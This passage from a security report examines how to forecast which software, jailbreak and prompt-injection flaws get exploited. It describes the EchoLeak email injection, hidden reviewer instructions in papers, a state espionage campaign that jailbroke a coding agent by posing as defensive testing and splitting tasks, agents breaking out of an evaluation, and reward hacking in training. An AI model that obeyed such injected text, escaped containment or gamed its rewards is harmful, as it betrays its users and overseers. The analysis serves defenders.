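Finally, a flaw's score is the same for everyone. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* concedes that the model has no data on which machines a company runs, how exposed they are or what protects them. Such details can matter a lot for AI agents. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) found that adding details of a system's setup changed the verdict on exploitability in 31% of AI-specific cases. In some systems, for example, only an optional tool used the flawed library, and the network blocked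 that tool from making outside connections.

### When exploit code becomes cheap

Public exploit code for a flaw used to be a good sign that attackers would target it, partly because writing the code took skill and people rarely bothered with unimportant flaws. If agents can write it for a few dollars, its existence gives defenders weaker evidence of a coming attack.

In the earlier example, attackers will exploit 300 of the 10,000 flaws. If exploit code is public for 1,000 flaws, including 200 of those 300, a flaw with public code has a 20% chance of being exploited and a flaw without it has a 1.1% chance, an 18-fold difference. If people then use agents to publish code for another 4,000 flaws chosen at random, and attackers don't change their plans, about 44 of those 4,000 will be flaws that attackers were going to exploit anyway. The chance that a flaw with public code is exploited falls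 to 4.9%, about four times the chance for a flaw without it.

Much of the new code doesn't work, which adds more noise. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the security company VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. The share of GitHub submissions that its reviewers accepted as real exploits fell from about 51% to 45%. Reviewers most often rejected submissions because they contained no exploit code, and many of those submissions were AI-written summaries. Peterson warns that many commercial products count such pages as signs of risk without checking them.

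The fall from 51% to 45% is noticeable but modest, and a model can learn to ignore junk. Version 5 of EPSS has a better classifier for exploit code, according to its developers. An exploit's inclusion in an established hacking tool should also remain informative, since someone has to decide that it is worth adding.

Working exploits that attackers keep to themselves are probably a bigger problem. Someone who can turn a patch into an attack overnight doesn't need to wait for public code, so defenders can take less reassurance from its absence. Deliberate manipulation also gets easier. Jacobs and colleagues had no evidence in 2023 that anyone was planting false signals or choosing low-scoring flaws on purpose, but an agent could now post hundreds of convincing false signals to distract defenders.

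### Using attacking agents to make the forecast

A defender could have an agent attack each flaw to test whether it can be exploited, rather than guess from public signs. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues proposed that defenders train hacking agents in closed replicas of real systems and use them to predict which flaws attackers could exploit under realistic constraints. Separate agents without hacking abilities would then learn from the results and help with repairs.

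Zhuo and colleagues discuss several objections: good records of complex attacks are scarce, agents still struggle with specialist security tools, and attackers may avoid agents because they are unreliable. They reply to the last that attackers have often adopted unreliable tools once those tools were cheap enough, because a few successes among thousands of attempts can pay for the rest. This autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks seems to strengthen that reply.

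The danger that the agents escape or leak is harder to dismiss. Zhuo and colleagues would restrict the most capable agents to isolated, closely monitored environments. But in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, so isolation can fail even at an experienced company.

Agents can already do part of this prediction by testing whether a flaw can be turned into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents inputs that trigger 898 real vulnerabilities and asked them to develop each one into a working attack. With safeguards switched off, the best models succeeded on what the paper calls a non-trivial fraction.

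An agent's success in attacking a flaw may do little to predict whether the flaw will be exploited in practice. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) used a team of agents to build a small application around each of 603 flawed packages and then attack it. The agents at least triggered the flaw in 67.8% of cases, at an average cost of $1.50. Their success rate stayed near 68% whether the flaw's EPSS score, an estimate of how likely it is to be exploited, was high or low.

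If this rate held for the 10,000 flaws in the example, the agents would flag about 6,800. The agents' success was unrelated to EPSS scores, so it may also be roughly unrelated to real attacks. In that case, they would flag about 204 of the 300 exploited flaws, an efficiency of 3%, which is no better than choosing at random. Even if they flagged all 300, efficiency would be only 4.4%. Attackers could exploit far more flaws than they do, so knowing that an attack is possible is less useful for predicting exploitation than knowing whether anyone wants to carry it out.

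That is a little unfair to the proposal, because *FORGE* made the attacks easy. Its agents designed each application so that the flaw was reachable, and triggering the flaw was the lowest of three levels of success. *FORGE* also left out memory errors in C and C++ programs, which are often harder to exploit. An agent attacking a faithful copy of a company's own network, with its defences running, would fail more often, and its failures would be more informative. The amount the agent spent on each success might predict exploitation even better.

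EPSS and agent testing work well together because EPSS estimates which flaws interest attackers, and an agent can check whether an attack would work on a particular network. At $1.50 each, testing the 600 flaws above the low EPSS threshold would cost $900. Testing on a realistic replica of the network would cost more, but if a third of the flaws turned out to be unreachable, the company could put off 200 repairs.

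### What a forecast for jailbreaks would need

A similar system for jailbreaks and prompt injections would need a stable unit to count. A CVE record refers to one flaw in particular versions of a program. For a jailbreak, the exact wording is too narrow a unit, since an agent can reword it for a few cents, and a category like "role-playing attacks" is too broad. A technique tested on a named version of a model would be a reasonable compromise. For a prompt injection, the record should also name the application and its permissions, because the same hidden text might have no effect on one email assistant but cause another to send files to a stranger.

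A forecast of which AI flaws will be exploited would also need a record of attempts, including failures. Intrusion sensors provide this for software, but only the developer can see the requests sent to its hosted model. The developer's filters could count how many accounts try each technique. Nobody can count attempts on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so any forecast would leave those out.

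Developers would then have to pool their data. The EPSS partners share private evidence of attacks, and the public sees only the scores. AI developers could similarly share weekly counts for each attack technique without revealing prompts or users' conversations. They may be reluctant, since a developer with good detection would report more misuse than one that doesn't look for it.

The hardest part is choosing an outcome to predict. EPSS works as a yes-or-no forecast because attackers ignore most software flaws. But once someone posts a working jailbreak for a popular chatbot, somebody will almost certainly try it within 30 days, so a forecast of 99% for every public jailbreak would be accurate but useless. Better outcomes to predict would be how many accounts will use the technique, or whether anyone will get a seriously dangerous answer. For prompt injections, the outcome could be whether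 an agent takes an action outside a test that its user didn't authorise.

Some of what a prediction model would need already exists. FAR.AI's leaderboard has a fixed definition of success and estimates what an attacker would pay. Gray Swan's contests record hundreds of thousands of attempts with clear outcomes, and FLARE-AI offers a common form for reports. But contestants attack whatever earns a prize, and criminals may want something different. Without records of real misuse, a model trained on contest data would predict which attacks win contests, not necessarily which flaws criminals exploit.

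### Severity scores for AI flaws

Severity scores don't depend on a history of attacks, so they are easier to extend to AI. CVSS already works tolerably for prompt injections that do conventional damage. In June 2025, for example, Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email trigger a leak of company data. The flaw received a CVE identifier and a critical rating, much as a conventional data leak would have.

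CVSS works badly for jailbreaks. Its base score counts damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent may harm none of these. A useful severity score for jailbreaks would have to reflect how dangerous the subject is, how much the answer adds to what is already public, how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, and how much skill the user needs.

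OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. It starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for features of an AI agent, such as its autonomy and the tools it can use. This adjustment is useful for prompt injections, where the damage depends mostly on what the agent can do, but much less useful for jailbreaks that only produce text. Like any severity score, the adjusted score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

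### Misuse that has already happened

Developers' reports are the best public evidence of how people use jailbreaks. Zhuo and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on what the company called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used the company's coding agent to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few. They told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

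This jailbreak didn't depend on a clever reusable prompt, so a forecast that tracked only known prompts would have missed the campaign. An attacker with a plausible story and some patience may not need the kind of universal jailbreak that FAR.AI searches for.

Such reports show that misuse happens but not how often, because a developer can report only what it detects and chooses which cases to publish. Ten reported cases could be nearly all the serious misuse or a tiny fraction of it. The reports also leave out people who run open-weight models, many of whom don't need a jailbreak.

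People have exploited trivial prompt injection flaws, while some serious ones are not known to have been exploited. Microsoft said that EchoLeak, one of the serious flaws, had affected no customers before it was fixed. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. The researchers who hid them had an obvious motive and needed little effort, but it's unclear whether the attack ever worked.

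Both examples date from 2025, when fewer people let agents read their email and spend their money. The current rate of attacks is probably higher than these examples suggest, and they offer little evidence about which injections criminals will choose.

### How likely each kind of flaw is to be exploited

The ratings in the next two tables are this report's judgement, based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. No model produced them, and nobody has tested them against later events. The first table compares the conditions that make a flaw attractive to exploit.

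| Kind of flaw | Attacker's gain | Attacker's cost | Reach | Reusability | Visibility to defenders | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Small for most users, very large for a few | Almost nothing to copy; from about $58 to over $14,200 to find a universal one | Anyone with access to the model | High for the trick, lower for exact wording | Fair on hosted models, none on downloaded copies | Hours to months; never for downloaded copies |
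| Prompt injection | The user's data, money or access | Cents per candidate | Any agent that reads outsiders' text | Medium; varies by model and task | Poor, because it looks like ordinary content | Minutes to remove a permission, months to retrain |
| Reward hack | A higher score for the model | No extra cost | One training run or test, then users of the model | High within the run | Poor if the developer looks only at scores | Hours for the scoring, weeks or more for a trained model |
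| AI-stack software flaw | Access keys, data and computing power | Almost nothing once working code is public | Every unpatched installation | High | Good on internet-facing machines | Days for a patch, often months for installation |

The second table gives the chance of exploitation. For flaws that outsiders exploit, the estimates assume a public flaw in a widely used product. A flaw that only one honest researcher knows about is less likely to be exploited, and how much less depends on how easily others can find it.

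| Flaw and event | Likelihood | Time scale | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a public, working jailbreak for a forbidden request | Over 95% | Days | People share and reuse prompts; developers' misuse reports | High |
| Someone uses a public, working prompt injection against a real user | 30% to 70% | Within a year | Hidden text in papers; high success rates in tests; few usable records of attacks | Low |
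| Training reinforces a reward hack that the model can easily reach | Over 80% | Within the same run | Controlled training experiments; hacks found in benchmarks | High for simple hacks, medium for rare ones |
| Sensors record an attack on an average AI-stack software flaw | 2% to 6% | Within a year | Exploitation rates for software in general | Medium |
| Sensors record an attack on an internet-facing AI program with a reliable public exploit | 20% to 50% | Often within weeks | The 37.1% rate in the 2019 study; attacks on Langflow and LiteLLM | Medium |

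A jailbreak is almost certain to be used for some forbidden request, but most such requests do little harm. A particular jailbreak is far less likely to contribute to a serious attack, and no public data would support a numerical estimate of that chance. Developers should therefore rank jailbreaks by how dangerous the answers are and how easily an attacker can get them, since all jailbreaks are about equally likely to be exploited.

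The range for prompt injection is wide because the evidence conflicts. Attacks take little effort and often work in tests, which suggests a high rate of exploitation. But attackers also need a way to profit, and stealing a password may still be easier than manipulating an assistant. An injection against an agent that can send money belongs near the top of the range, while one that can only spoil a summary probably belongs near the bottom. Until there are better records, a company can use its agent's permissions as a rough substitute for a forecast.

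For AI-stack software, the gap between the last two rows matters more than either number. A team with 100 flaws in this software can expect attackers to try only a handful, and it can identify many of the likely ones from CISA's list, EPSS scores and a check of which machines are exposed. The 2% to 6% range could soon be too low, since it comes mostly from years when writing an exploit took an expert. If agents make obscure programs worth attacking, the first sign should be more attacks on flaws with low EPSS scores. EPSS's makers could measure this every month with the data they already collect.
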